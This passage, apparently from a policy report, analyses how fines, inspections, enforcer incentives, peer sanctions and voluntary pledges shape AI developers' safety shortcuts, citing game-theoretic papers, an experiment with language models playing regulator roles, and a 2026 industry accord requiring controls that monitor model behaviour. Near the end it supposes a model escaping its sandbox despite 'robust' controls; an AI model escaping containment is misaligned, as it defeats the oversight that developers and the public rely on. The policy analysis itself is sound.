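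In an example with invented numbers, revenue is four times the final safety level, the companies split it equally, and adding *x* units of safety costs a company *x*².

| Minimum safety standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
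| 1.1 for the developer, 2.2 for the specialist | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Without any rule, each company adds one unit of safety. If the regulator requires only the specialist to ensure a final level of 1.8, the developer knows the specialist will have to reach that level even without its help. By adding nothing, the developer saves a cost of 1 and loses only 0.4 in revenue. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it does all the work, and the product ends up less safe than without the rule. In this example, any standard above 1.5 and below 2 has the same effect.

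Standards for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Each unit of safety that one company adds also earns revenue for the other, so without a rule both add too little. Joint standards require each company to add a little more, and each gains from the other's extra effort. Laufer and colleagues also simulated companies that invest in performance as well as safety. In one simulation with three specialists, a rule that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

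This result concerns which companies a rule should cover, since companies in the theoretical model always meet the standard and nobody needs to detect or fine violations. The laws in California, Illinois and New York and Article 101 of the AI Act apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires. The theoretical model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is doubtful when the people at risk are not the customers, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The same mechanism could still appear elsewhere. A developer that knows its business customers must test every application before use has less reason to test its AI model thoroughly.

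### Companies that could not pay

Fines can be raised if small ones fail, but no penalty can take more from a company than it has. A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for therefore has too little reason to prevent that harm. The legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its model could cause $1 trillion of damage. A $5 billion precaution would reduce the chance of this from 2 percent to 1 percent. The precaution would save society an average of $10 billion, twice what it costs. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so the precaution is worth just $1 billion to it. Raising the fine for a catastrophe to $10 trillion would not make the precaution worth any more to the developer.

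Penalizing the shortcut itself avoids much of the problem, because the company still has its money when the enforcer acts. Under the state laws, an attorney general can seek a penalty for a breach of the safety framework even if nobody was harmed. The EU can likewise fine a provider for breaking the rules without waiting for an accident.

Such penalties still do little to deter a developer that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race. It may take a risky shortcut because its owners keep the gains if the shortcut works, while its creditors bear much of the loss if it fails. California's civil penalties also do not apply to a company with less than $500 million in revenue, even if it has plenty of investors' money and trains a frontier model, because it does not count as a large frontier developer.

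### Wrongly accused developers

Severe penalties also make every mistaken accusation more harmful. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies this problem with a model of an institution, such as a lender, that decides which applicants to accept. Applicants can qualify honestly, for instance by earning a credential, or report false information. The lender chooses how often to check and how much an applicant loses when a check exposes a lie.

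In one of their examples, earning the credential costs the applicant 0.6. Lying about assets costs 0.2, plus another 2 if the lie is exposed. If the lender checks 5 percent of statements, lying costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If it checks 40 percent, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. By Becker's condition, the expected penalty only has to exceed the 0.4 saved by lying, so any check rate above 20 percent would be enough.

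Checks can be wrong. Once the lender checks often enough to deter liars, more checks catch no additional liars but still wrongly flag honest applicants. If the lender checks very often, honest applicants stop applying. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore argue for the lowest level of checking that still deters lying.

The lender can reach that level with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and severe ones, because applicants respond only to the check rate multiplied by the penalty. If the lender pays for the checks but does not bear the harm to people it wrongly punishes, it does best with the most severe penalty the law allows and as few checks as possible. The best choice for society includes that harm. If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty is

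√(2(*qa* + *c*)/(*kqa*)).

Here *q* is the share of honest applicants, *a* is how often a check flags an honest applicant compared with how often it exposes a liar, *c* is the cost of checking, and *k* is the weight given to harm from false accusations.

With the invented values *q* = 0.5, *a* = 0.2, *c* = 0.1 and *k* = 1, the best penalty for society is 2. If lying saves an applicant 0.5, the lender should check 25 percent of applications. If the law allows penalties of up to 10, a lender that ignores the harm to wrongly accused applicants will choose a penalty of 10 and check only 5 percent. It then wrongly accuses a fifth as many people, but each suffers 25 times as much harm, so the total harm is five times as large.

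The gain from lying does not appear in the formula for the penalty. When that gain doubles, society does best if the lender checks twice as often and leaves the penalty unchanged. For AI, this would mean that as the race becomes more valuable, governments should first pay for more inspections and only then consider larger fines.

That advice seems reasonable for AI developers, but the model describes a lender, which sees thousands of applicants and can measure how often its checks are wrong. An AI regulator deals with a handful of companies and may have no reliable way to tell a careless developer from an unlucky one. The model also assumes that the lender announces its check rate and keeps to it, which a regulator under political pressure may not do.

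The prediction about severe penalties applies least well here, because the lender loses nothing when an applicant is punished. An enforcer with a stake in the developer shares the loss, so a larger penalty can make it less willing to act. It also has to pay for inspections, so it may well choose to inspect rarely and set mild penalties. The small state fines are consistent with this, but they could equally reflect legislators' doubts about how dangerous the models are.

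### Delay, suspension and other penalties

A fine costs a developer money but leaves its lead intact, while a forced delay removes the lead. In the 100-step race from the previous section, an unsafe developer finishes about 33 rounds before a careful rival. If an enforcer stops the unsafe developer for 34 rounds, the rival finishes first and takes the prize.

At a disaster risk of 0.6, switching to unsafe work against a careful rival raised a developer's payoff from 51 to 61 per round. If being caught means a delay that loses the developer the prize, switching stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about one in six. At that detection rate, a fine would have to be about as large as the whole prize to have the same effect. If shortcuts are already common, detection has to be more likely, because a careful developer then wins only if the enforcer stops its rival. In that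 case, careful work becomes the better choice when the chance of detection reaches about three in ten.

To set a delay, an enforcer needs to know how much time the shortcut saved, but not what the prize is worth. In this example, a delay of 30 rounds would achieve almost nothing, since the unsafe developer would still finish three rounds ahead. The enforcer must also act before the race is over. A court case that takes years can still end in a fine, but by then a delay may be useless. Acting quickly means acting on weaker evidence, and a careful developer stopped by mistake may never regain its position.

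A developer ordered to stop one project can move its staff and computers to another, so the order has to cover the work that produces the lead. A delay imposed by one country also helps competitors elsewhere, including careless ones. The calculation above leaves out this effect because it has only two developers, both within the enforcer's reach.

Suspending a product already on sale instead cuts the developer's current revenue. For the company with $70 billion in revenue, losing all sales for 11 days would cost as much as the maximum EU fine. A suspension in the EU alone would cost less per day, and the company could keep training its next model. Suspension therefore hurts a company that depends on current sales much more than one that is betting on a future prize. It also hurts customers who rely on the product, which gives the enforcer another reason to hesitate.

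The EU's power to order a model off its market also depends partly on fines. A company that expected to earn more than the maximum fine by staying might choose to pay a single fine rather than obey.

Making a developer surrender its profits fits the penalty to the gain, so legislators do not have to guess a suitable amount in advance. But surrender alone cannot deter unless detection is certain. A developer that keeps its profit four times out of five and returns it once still comes out ahead. Surrender works better when combined with a fine. The deterrence condition then becomes

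*d*(*G* + *F*) > *G*.

In the example above, this would let the EU fine deter shortcuts worth up to $525 million, rather than $420 million. The hard part is working out which profits came from the shortcut. The cost of a skipped test is easy to estimate, but lawyers could argue for years about how many customers a company won by launching two months early.

Personal liability punishes the people who make the decisions. An executive who owns shares may gain a fortune from a successful launch and lose little when the company pays a fine. A ban from running AI companies, or prison in serious cases, would give that executive more to lose, even if the company had no money left. The penalty sections of the three state laws and Article 101 apply to developers and providers, and none sets out a penalty for an executive who approved a shortcut. Personal penalties require proof of what a particular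 person knew, so they may also encourage executives to avoid written warnings. But they take no money directly from the company, so an enforcer with a stake in its revenue would lose less by punishing an executive than by imposing a large fine.

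## When an enforcer will bear the cost of punishing

Becker's deterrence condition assumes a fixed chance of being caught, but in practice an enforcer decides how often to look for shortcuts and whether to punish the ones it finds, and both take resources. The regulation game by Alalawi and colleagues models these decisions.

### Users, developers and regulators

The full game adds a third player, the user, who decides whether to adopt an AI system without knowing whether it is safe. The developer earns 4 if the user adopts, spends 0.5 on safe work and loses 1.5 if the regulator punishes it. The regulator's funding of 4 also depends on adoption. In the table, which uses values from the modellers' simulations, rules and monitoring (*c*) and punishing (*v*) each cost the regulator 0.5, and an unsafe system slightly harms its user.

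| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 4 − *c* = 3.5 |
| Adopts | Safe | Does not | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 4 − *c* − *v* = 3 |
| Adopts | Unsafe | Does not | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuses | Safe | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −*c* = −0.5 |
| Refuses | Safe | Does not | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
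| Refuses | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −*c* = −0.5 |
| Refuses | Unsafe | Does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for the regulator's net gain from enforcing, −*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*, comes from comparing each row of the table in which the regulator enforces with the row below it. The funding of 4 appears in both rows or in neither, so it cancels out. Enforcing always lowers the regulator's payoff by *c*, and by a further *v* when a user has adopted an unsafe system. This happens with probability *x*(1 − *y*), where *x* is the share of users who adopt and *y* is the share of developers who work safely. With these numbers, the regulator loses between 0.5 and 1 whenever it enforces.

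Developers would work safely if enough regulators enforced. When all users adopt, the threshold is one third of regulators, because a one-third chance of losing 1.5 equals the 0.5 that a developer gives up by working safely. Raising the punishment to 15 would lower the threshold to one in thirty, but the share of regulators that enforce falls to zero at either level of punishment.

Users then all adopt unsafe AI if it is still somewhat useful to them. If it harms them, they stop using AI, and the regulators lose their funding too. A single regulator can't prevent this by doing its job, because in this version users can't tell it apart from the other regulators.

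### A reward for catching violators

Alalawi and colleagues next let the government pay a reward *r* to a regulator that catches an unsafe developer whose system people use. The net gain from enforcing becomes

−*c* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *v*).

The regulator can gain from enforcing, but only while there are enough violators to catch. In one set of simulations, *c* is 0.5 and *r* − *v* is 1.5. If all users adopt and 90 percent of developers take shortcuts, the regulator gains 0.85 by enforcing. It gains 0.25 if 50 percent take shortcuts, loses 0.2 if 20 percent do, and loses the full 0.5 if every developer complies. It breaks even when one third of developers take shortcuts.

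Several of the simulations produce a cycle. Shortcuts are common at first, so regulators enforce to collect rewards. Developers respond by working safely, which leaves regulators with few rewards to collect. They stop enforcing, and shortcuts return. A bigger reward only lowers the violation rate at which enforcement breaks even. If *r* − *v* doubles to 3, that rate falls to one sixth, but regulators still lose 0.5 by enforcing at full compliance, however large the reward.

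The reward also has to cover the cost of finding and punishing a violation. When Alalawi and colleagues raise this cost, *c*, to 5, the reward has to exceed 5.5, which is more than the regulator's entire income from adoption. They consider high costs plausible for frontier AI because testing a large model requires expensive computers and scarce experts, and regulators compete with developers for both. They recommend that governments build up their own testing capacity and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

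### Language models in the same game

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game. Three copies of the same model, either Mistral Large or OpenAI's GPT-4o, acted as the user, the developer and the regulator. The copies could not talk to one another, and they played either once or for ten rounds, with *c* at 0.5 or 5.

In the single-round games where users knew nothing about the regulator's record, GPT-4o regulators enforced more often when the reward was larger, as the theory predicts, but they also enforced fairly often when enforcement was expensive, which it does not predict. GPT-4o users mostly refused to adopt. When the enforcement cost *c* was 5, Mistral Large users tended to adopt, developers to work safely and regulators to enforce, all at once, although a regulator facing a safe developer would have saved 5 by not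 enforcing.

With GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so over ten rounds. This only loosely resembles the decay of enforcement in the theory, which happens because developers comply. Here, compliance and enforcement declined together. With Mistral Large, cooperation dipped in the early rounds and then recovered.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes to regulation picked up in training. They acknowledge that this is a guess, and the experiment did not test it. Both models are also far behind those of late 2026. Since the choice of model changed the outcome so much, the experiment is weak evidence of how a human regulator, or a newer model advising one, would act.

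### The inspection game

The cycle of rewards and shortcuts has the same structure as an older, simpler model. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) criticised economists for treating the police like the weather. The police patrol less when drivers keep to the speed limit, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas. Looking only at how a fine affects drivers therefore misses its effect on the police.

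In the inspection game, a developer gains *G* from a shortcut and pays a fine *F* if the enforcer inspects. An inspection costs the enforcer *k*. Catching a violation is worth *R* to the enforcer, whether as a bonus, public credit or the satisfaction of doing the job. *F* is larger than *G*, and *R* is larger than *k*.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the enforcer always inspects, the developer complies, and then inspecting is a waste of money. If the enforcer never inspects, the developer takes the shortcut, and then inspecting pays. The only equilibrium is one in which both vary their behaviour so that neither can gain by changing it. The enforcer is indifferent when the violation rate multiplied by *R* equals *k*, and the developer is indifferent when the inspection rate multiplied by *F* equals *G*. This gives

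violation rate = *k*/*R*,  inspection rate = *G*/*F*.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If *k* is 1 and *R* is 10, developers take the shortcut 10 percent of the time. If the shortcut gains a developer 4 and the fine is 20, the enforcer inspects 20 percent of the time. Doubling the fine to 40 cuts inspections to 10 percent and leaves violations at 10 percent. The heavier fine deters developers in the short run, but the enforcer then has fewer violations to catch and inspects less, until violations return to their old level.

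Tsebelis applied this result to regulated industries and concluded that a government wanting fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs. Rewarding good behaviour fails for the same reason as raising fines. A subsidy for safe work would lower the developer's gain from the shortcut, and the enforcer would again respond by inspecting less.

The result does not cover fines smaller than the gain. Tsebelis mentions in a note that firms facing such fines may prefer to break the rules and take their chances in court. California caps its fines at $1 million, so a developer with a shortcut worth $100 million is in that position. Raising a fine from below the gain to above it can therefore reduce violations a great deal, but further increases have no effect in this model.

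### How people play it

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the prediction on 196 people in a Leipzig computer laboratory. The participants earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect. A theft brought the thief 5 points, an inspection cost 5, and catching a thief brought the inspector 10. The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the thirty rounds and 25 in the other half.

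According to the theory, people should have stolen half the time at either fine, and the heavier fine should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent. Inspections fell by less than that, too little to cancel out the deterrent effect, so thefts fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are worse strategists than the theory assumes. Fifteen rounds at each fine may also be too few for inspectors to learn how little they need to inspect. A regulator with years of experience and a finance department might come closer to the prediction.

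A newer experiment suggests that enforcers may not cut back on monitoring when sanctions rise. In *Opening the Black Box* by Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), 675 people played in groups of three. One member could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose the chance of catching the thief, paying more for a higher chance. Enforcers chose higher detection rates for higher sanctions when a participant had deliberately set the sanction, but its size made no difference when a computer had drawn it at random. Potential thieves did not expect heavier sanctions to come with closer monitoring, so a developer may also fail to notice that a regulator has become stricter.

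Doubt about guilt can make an enforcer less willing to punish. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, found in a laboratory experiment that participants acting as judges were less likely to punish a suspect when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain. They cared much more about sparing the innocent than about punishing the guilty. Evidence that an AI developer took a shortcut will often be uncertain, so a very large fine could make even an enforcer with no commercial stake hesitate.

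Computer simulations also show that the theoretical result does not always hold. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models people who copy successful neighbours. In a very large population, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles, and the average crime rate is still *k*/*R*. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, very heavy penalties usually ended crime permanently, because they caused such large swings that crime came close to zero and chance then removed the last offenders. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also worked well, and intermediate penalties worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty no longer mattered.

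Crime could not return once it disappeared in these simulations because people only copied behaviour that already existed. An AI developer can think of a shortcut without copying anyone, so heavy penalties probably would not end unsafe development permanently. The swings in crime may matter more, because in the large population a very heavy penalty pushed crime close to 100 percent at the peak of each cycle, even though the average stayed the same. An average of 10 percent is less reassuring if it includes periods when nearly every developer cuts corners.

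### An enforcer with a stake

The fine in Tsebelis's game costs the enforcer nothing. The following extension, an illustration with invented numbers and not a published result, gives the enforcer a stake *a*, so that it bears that share of the developer's loss. Catching a violation is then worth *R* − *aF* instead of *R*, and the violation rate becomes

*k*/(*R* − *aF*).

The developer's gain from the shortcut does not appear, even though the enforcer shares in it. The developer keeps this gain whether or not the enforcer inspects, so it does not affect the enforcer's choice. The table uses *k* = 1, *R* = 10 and *G* = 4.

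| Stake | Fine | Value of a catch to the enforcer | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 2 | 50% | 20% |

With a fine of 20, an enforcer's stake of 0.25 doubles violations compared with no stake, and a stake of 0.4 multiplies them by five. At 0.45, the enforcer gains only as much from catching a violation as the inspection costs. Above that, the enforcer stops inspecting and every developer takes the shortcut.

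With a stake of 0.2, doubling the fine raises violations from 17 to 50 percent. The heavier fine costs the enforcer 8 instead of 4, so catching a violation is worth 2 to it instead of 6. An inspection that costs 1 is now worthwhile only if it finds a violation at least half the time. Until violations become that common, the enforcer does better by not inspecting, and developers learn that they can commit more violations without being punished.

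An outsider could not infer the enforcer's stake from how often it inspects. At a fine of 20, the enforcer inspects 20 percent of the time whether its stake is 0 or 0.4, because the inspection rate depends only on the developer's payoffs. An enforcer with the larger stake tolerates more violations before it inspects that often, so an outsider would need an independent estimate of how common violations are to detect the difference.

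A fine can also be both too small to deter the developer and too large for the enforcer to impose. It deters only if it exceeds *G*, the value of the shortcut to the developer, and the enforcer will inspect only if the fine is below (*R* − *k*)/*a*. With a stake of 0.2, that upper limit is 45. If the shortcut is worth 4, any fine between 4 and 45 has some effect. If it is worth 50, as it might be when a lead decides the race, no fine works, because it would have to exceed 50 to deter the developer and the enforcer would not impose anything above 45.

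Cheaper inspections reduce violations whatever the stake is. With a stake of 0.2 and a fine of 20, halving the cost of an inspection cuts violations from 17 to 8 percent. Compulsory access to test records and tips from employees would both lower the cost of finding each violation. More public credit for catching violators also reduces violations, which fall to 8 percent if *R* rises from 10 to 16.

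### Paying the enforcer from the fine

An enforcer could also keep a share *h* of the fine, which would make a catch worth *R* + (*h* − *a*)*F* to it. If *h* is smaller than the stake *a*, a heavier fine still raises violations. If the two are equal, they cancel out, and violations return to 10 percent, the rate for an enforcer without a stake. If *h* is larger, a heavier fine lowers violations. With a stake of 0.2 and a kept share of 0.5, violations are 6.3 percent at a fine of 20 and 4.5 percent at a fine of 40.

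The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler considered how to pay enforcers in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). Their main worry was bribery, since a heavier fine makes a developer willing to pay more to escape it. One of their remedies was to pay officials so well that they would not risk losing their jobs. This works less well when the enforcer shares the developer's commercial interests, because an official can be fired for taking a bribe but usually breaks no rule by deciding that a case against an important employer isn't worth pursuing.

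Becker and Stigler's other remedy was to let private enforcers compete to catch offenders and keep the fines. William Landes and Richard Posner objected in 1975 that this leads to too much enforcement. A high fine is supposed to save money on enforcement, but it attracts more enforcers if they get to keep it.

If the enforcer keeps only part of the fine, the developer may be able to bribe it. Suppose the enforcer in the example with a stake of 0.2 keeps 30 percent. At a fine of 20, reporting a violation is worth 12 to the enforcer, and the developer would pay up to 20 to suppress the report. Any bribe between 12 and 20 makes both better off, unless they fear being caught. At a fine of 40, the range widens to between 14 and 40. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied a similar problem in *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (1995), with an inspector who monitors a polluting factory. They found that a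 heavier penalty for corruption can raise the bribe instead of preventing it. They also concluded that tolerating bribes is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors, even though the hope of a bribe does make them monitor more closely.

Enforcers funded by fines may also pursue the wrong cases. The US Department of Justice found in 2015 that Ferguson, Missouri, had shaped its policing around raising revenue instead of public safety. An AI regulator with the same incentive might concentrate on missing disclosure statements, which are easy to prove, and neglect badly isolated test systems, which are hard to find. It would also gain from accusing careful developers whenever it had enough evidence to win a settlement.

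A government that pays per catch also has trouble telling how hard the enforcer is working. Suppose an agency oversees 100 projects. If it inspects 10 percent of them, 50 take shortcuts and it catches 5. If it inspects half of them, only 10 take shortcuts and it again catches 5. The government pays the same in both cases, so the agency chooses the cheaper option of inspecting 10 percent. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses the general problem and finds that a higher expected punishment can even reduce deterrence, because it lowers the most intensive monitoring the government can get from the agency. If the agency itself strongly wants to curb crime, the government can instead get only intensive monitoring. Instead of paying per catch, the government could pay the enforcer in every case and take the money back if it missed a violation.

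### Committing to inspections in advance

Everything so far assumes that the enforcer can inspect less often when violations become rare. If it must keep to a fixed rate, it can deter violations altogether. With a 25 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 20, a developer faces an expected fine of 5, which is more than the 4 it would gain from the shortcut, so it complies. An enforcer bound to that rate never collects a fine, so its stake in the developer costs it nothing. A heavier fine also becomes useful again, because a fine of 40 deters the shortcut at an inspection rate just above 10 percent.

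The promise is hard to keep. Tsebelis points out that if police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, violations stop and the police then want to patrol less. Each inspection now costs 1 and finds nothing, so an enforcer that cares only about its catches would rather make no promise. Spreading a fixed number of inspections over time does not solve this. *Recursive Inspection Games*, a 2014 analysis of repeated inspections, finds that both sides still act at random as long as the inspector has inspections left but not enough for every remaining period.

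Someone else therefore has to bind the enforcer. A legislature can fix the number of inspections by law, fund them separately and have the dates drawn by lottery. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, so they are present whether or not anyone expects a violation. Illinois's yearly audit requirement for large AI developers works similarly, because the auditor has to come even after years of good results.

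An enforcer that has committed to inspecting may still choose not to punish. Once it has paid for an inspection and found a violation, it gains from imposing the fine only if *R*, the value of the catch, exceeds *aF*, its share of the fine. If its stake is 0.2 and the catch is worth 10, it will impose a fine of 40, which costs it 8, but not a fine of 60, which would cost it 12. A developer that expects the enforcer to drop the case can ignore even frequent inspections. Illinois's law has the same gap, since it requires the audit but lets the attorney general decide whether to seek a penalty.

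## Rival developers and industry bodies as enforcers

A careful AI developer has its own reason to punish a careless rival, because it may lose the race if the rival gets ahead. An attorney general, by contrast, loses little by dropping a case. The developer may also learn early about a rival's safety shortcuts, because AI companies hire one another's staff. However, reporting or shunning a competitor takes effort, and the company doing it is also trying to win the race.

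### Slowing a rival down

Han and colleagues added peer sanctions to their race model. A punisher always works safely. If its rival worked unsafely in the previous round, the punisher cuts the rival's speed by *n* and its own by *m*. In practice, a developer might punish a rival by reporting the misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share research with it.

Suppose that a sanction slows both companies equally, so that *m* = *n*. When punishers and unsafe developers are equally common and the prize is large, punishers earn more if

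*p* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*), with *r* = (*W* − *m*)/(*s* − *m*).

Here *r* is the number of rounds the slowed race lasts. The table shows the formula's results for the 100-step race in which unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work.

| Speed each company loses | Rounds until the unsafe developer wins | Punishers spread if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
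| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 or more | never | 0.33 |

A sanction that stops both companies would remove the entire dilemma zone, which runs from 0.33 to 0.78. Even a sanction of 1 helps, although it brings the punisher to a standstill and the unsafe rival still wins. The rival takes 198 rounds to win its prize instead of 67, which cuts the prize from 150 to about 50 per round. Punishment works here even when both companies lose the same amount, whereas in most models of cooperation it works only if the punisher loses much less than the offender.

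When payoffs are counted over the whole race instead of per round, the unsafe developer still collects its 10,000, but later. A developer with patient investors might accept that delay, and few boards would halt their own company to impose it on a rival.

The outcome changes when punishment slows the punisher much less than its target. If *m* is 0.3 and *n* is 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and its rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins after about 142 rounds. It earns about 72 per round, compared with 51 against a rival that works safely. An unsafe developer that always loses gains nothing from its speed, so punishers spread even when the risk of disaster is zero. Such sanctions therefore cause the over-regulation that Han and colleagues found at low risk.

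### Why each company waits for another

In a two-company race, only the safe company can punish the unsafe one. Adding a second safe company to the example changes the calculation. Either safe company can now punish the unsafe one by slowing itself from a speed of 1 to 0.7. If only one does, the other safe company wins the prize. If both punish, they split the prize, and if neither does, the unsafe company wins it.

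A safe company gets 5,000 if it and its safe competitor both punish the unsafe company, and 10,000 if only the competitor does. If the competitor does not punish, the company gets none of the prize either way. Punishing never earns a safe company more than not punishing, so neither punishes and the unsafe company wins.

A slower version of this problem appears even in the two-company simulations. Once every company works safely, companies willing to punish earn as much as those that are not, so the unwilling can become common by chance. Unsafe developers then spread until punishers return.

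Rewards suffer more from free-riding. Han and colleagues let a safe company speed up another safe company by *n*, for instance by lending staff or sharing knowledge, at a cost of *m* to its own speed. Companies that give such rewards out-earn unsafe ones if

*p* > 1 − (1 + *n* − *m*)/(3*s*).

The reward therefore helps only if it speeds up the receiver more than it slows the giver. With *m* = 0.3 and *n* = 1, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.62. But a company that accepts help without returning it moves at speed 2 while the giver moves at 0.7, and it takes the whole prize. Givers stayed rare in the simulations, although they helped other safe companies displace unsafe ones.

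In most cases in the dilemma zone, punishment reduced unsafe work at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only when they had a high cost to the giver and were worth far more to the receiver, for example a cost of 1.5 for a gain of 3. When companies could use both, the results were close to those with punishment alone.

### Safety as a pretext

In the model, only safe companies punish, and only for real shortcuts. Han and colleagues mention that a company might also slow a competitor for bad reasons, for example with a cyber-attack, but they leave this out. Under the same payoffs, a company would have a strong incentive to do so. If it used the sanction that takes little from the punisher against a careful rival, it would halt the rival and earn about 73 per round instead of 51. If nobody checked the accusation, the company would earn slightly more than it would by punishing a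 rival for a real shortcut.

American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, did something similar in 1980. The National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states adopt as law, was about to vote on allowing plastic conduit. The steel companies argued that plastic was a fire hazard, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel companies' actions from competition law. Plastic may have carried some risk, but the steel companies should not have decided how much, because they were selling the competing product.

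Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, has warned against AI companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A rival's accusation is still useful as a tip, but it becomes dangerous when the rival also decides the punishment.

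### Punishing only broken promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two companies choose whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before the race, each can pledge to work safely, at a small cost. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. A company that breaks its pledge can be slowed down, but one that openly refused to pledge can't.

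Besides companies that always work safely without a pledge, the model has four types:

- Punishers keep their pledge and slow down a partner that breaks its own.
- Free riders keep their pledge but leave punishment to others.
- Cheaters pledge and then work unsafely.
- Open risk-takers refuse to pledge and work unsafely.

Punishers and free riders work safely only under an agreement. If the other company refuses, they take shortcuts too.

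Two companies that pledge to work safely and keep their word each earn 51 per round, minus the small cost of pledging. If either refuses to pledge, both work unsafely and each earns 61.6 at a risk of 0.2, but only 30.8 at a risk of 0.6. Companies do better by refusing at the lower risk, where nobody punishes them for it, and by pledging at the higher one. A refuser can't earn the 61 that an unsafe developer gets against a careful one, because its rival also works unsafely. Each company therefore wants the agreement exactly when both would benefit from it, and no regulator has to know the risk. In the simulations, open risk-takers dominated at low risk, and punishers dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At high risk, most companies worked safely without any pledge.

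The sanction is meant to stop cheaters, who would earn 61 against a free rider at a risk of 0.6. When the punisher lost as much as the cheater from a punishment, some cheaters survived. Han and colleagues also replaced the punishing rival with an outside institution, such as the EU, and got similar results. That institution always punishes and loses nothing by doing so, which leaves out the problem of an enforcer with a stake in the outcome.

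Threatening to drop safety work is a strange basis for an agreement, because no AI company could comfortably announce that it will stop testing its models unless a competitor signs. But if the company stays careful anyway, a competitor that refuses to sign can exploit it. Han and colleagues report similar results for companies that work safely with or without an agreement, but the captions to those results describe a different change to the model. By the payoffs above, a competitor that refuses would again earn 61 against such a company.

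Letting developers refuse to pledge is also harmless only if they bear all the damage themselves. If outsiders could lose as much as the prize is worth, society would already prefer safe work at a risk of 0.2, but companies would still decline to pledge, and no one could punish them under these rules.

The model also assumes that each company sees what the other did in the previous round, but real shortcuts happen inside a company's own systems. Outsiders can catch a broken promise only if the promise is specific and someone has the access to check it.

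### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its clauses at length. Each company undertakes to add four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
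2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may "over time" make sense to turn the steps into law.

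The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, as the National Law Review points out. It also sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and critics doubt the independence of auditors the companies choose.

Like the pledge in the commitment model, the Accord is voluntary, and companies that don't sign face no punishment. But unlike the pledge, it has no sanction for breaking the promise. A cheater can therefore sign as easily as a careful company, so competitors learn very little from a signature. The promise is also vague. If a model escaped from its sandbox, its developer could argue that its controls had been "robust" but had failed anyway.

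The signatories have since made part of the promise easier to check by setting deadlines. They met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet. But these deadlines are for setting up the system, and CNA's report mentions no penalty for missing them.

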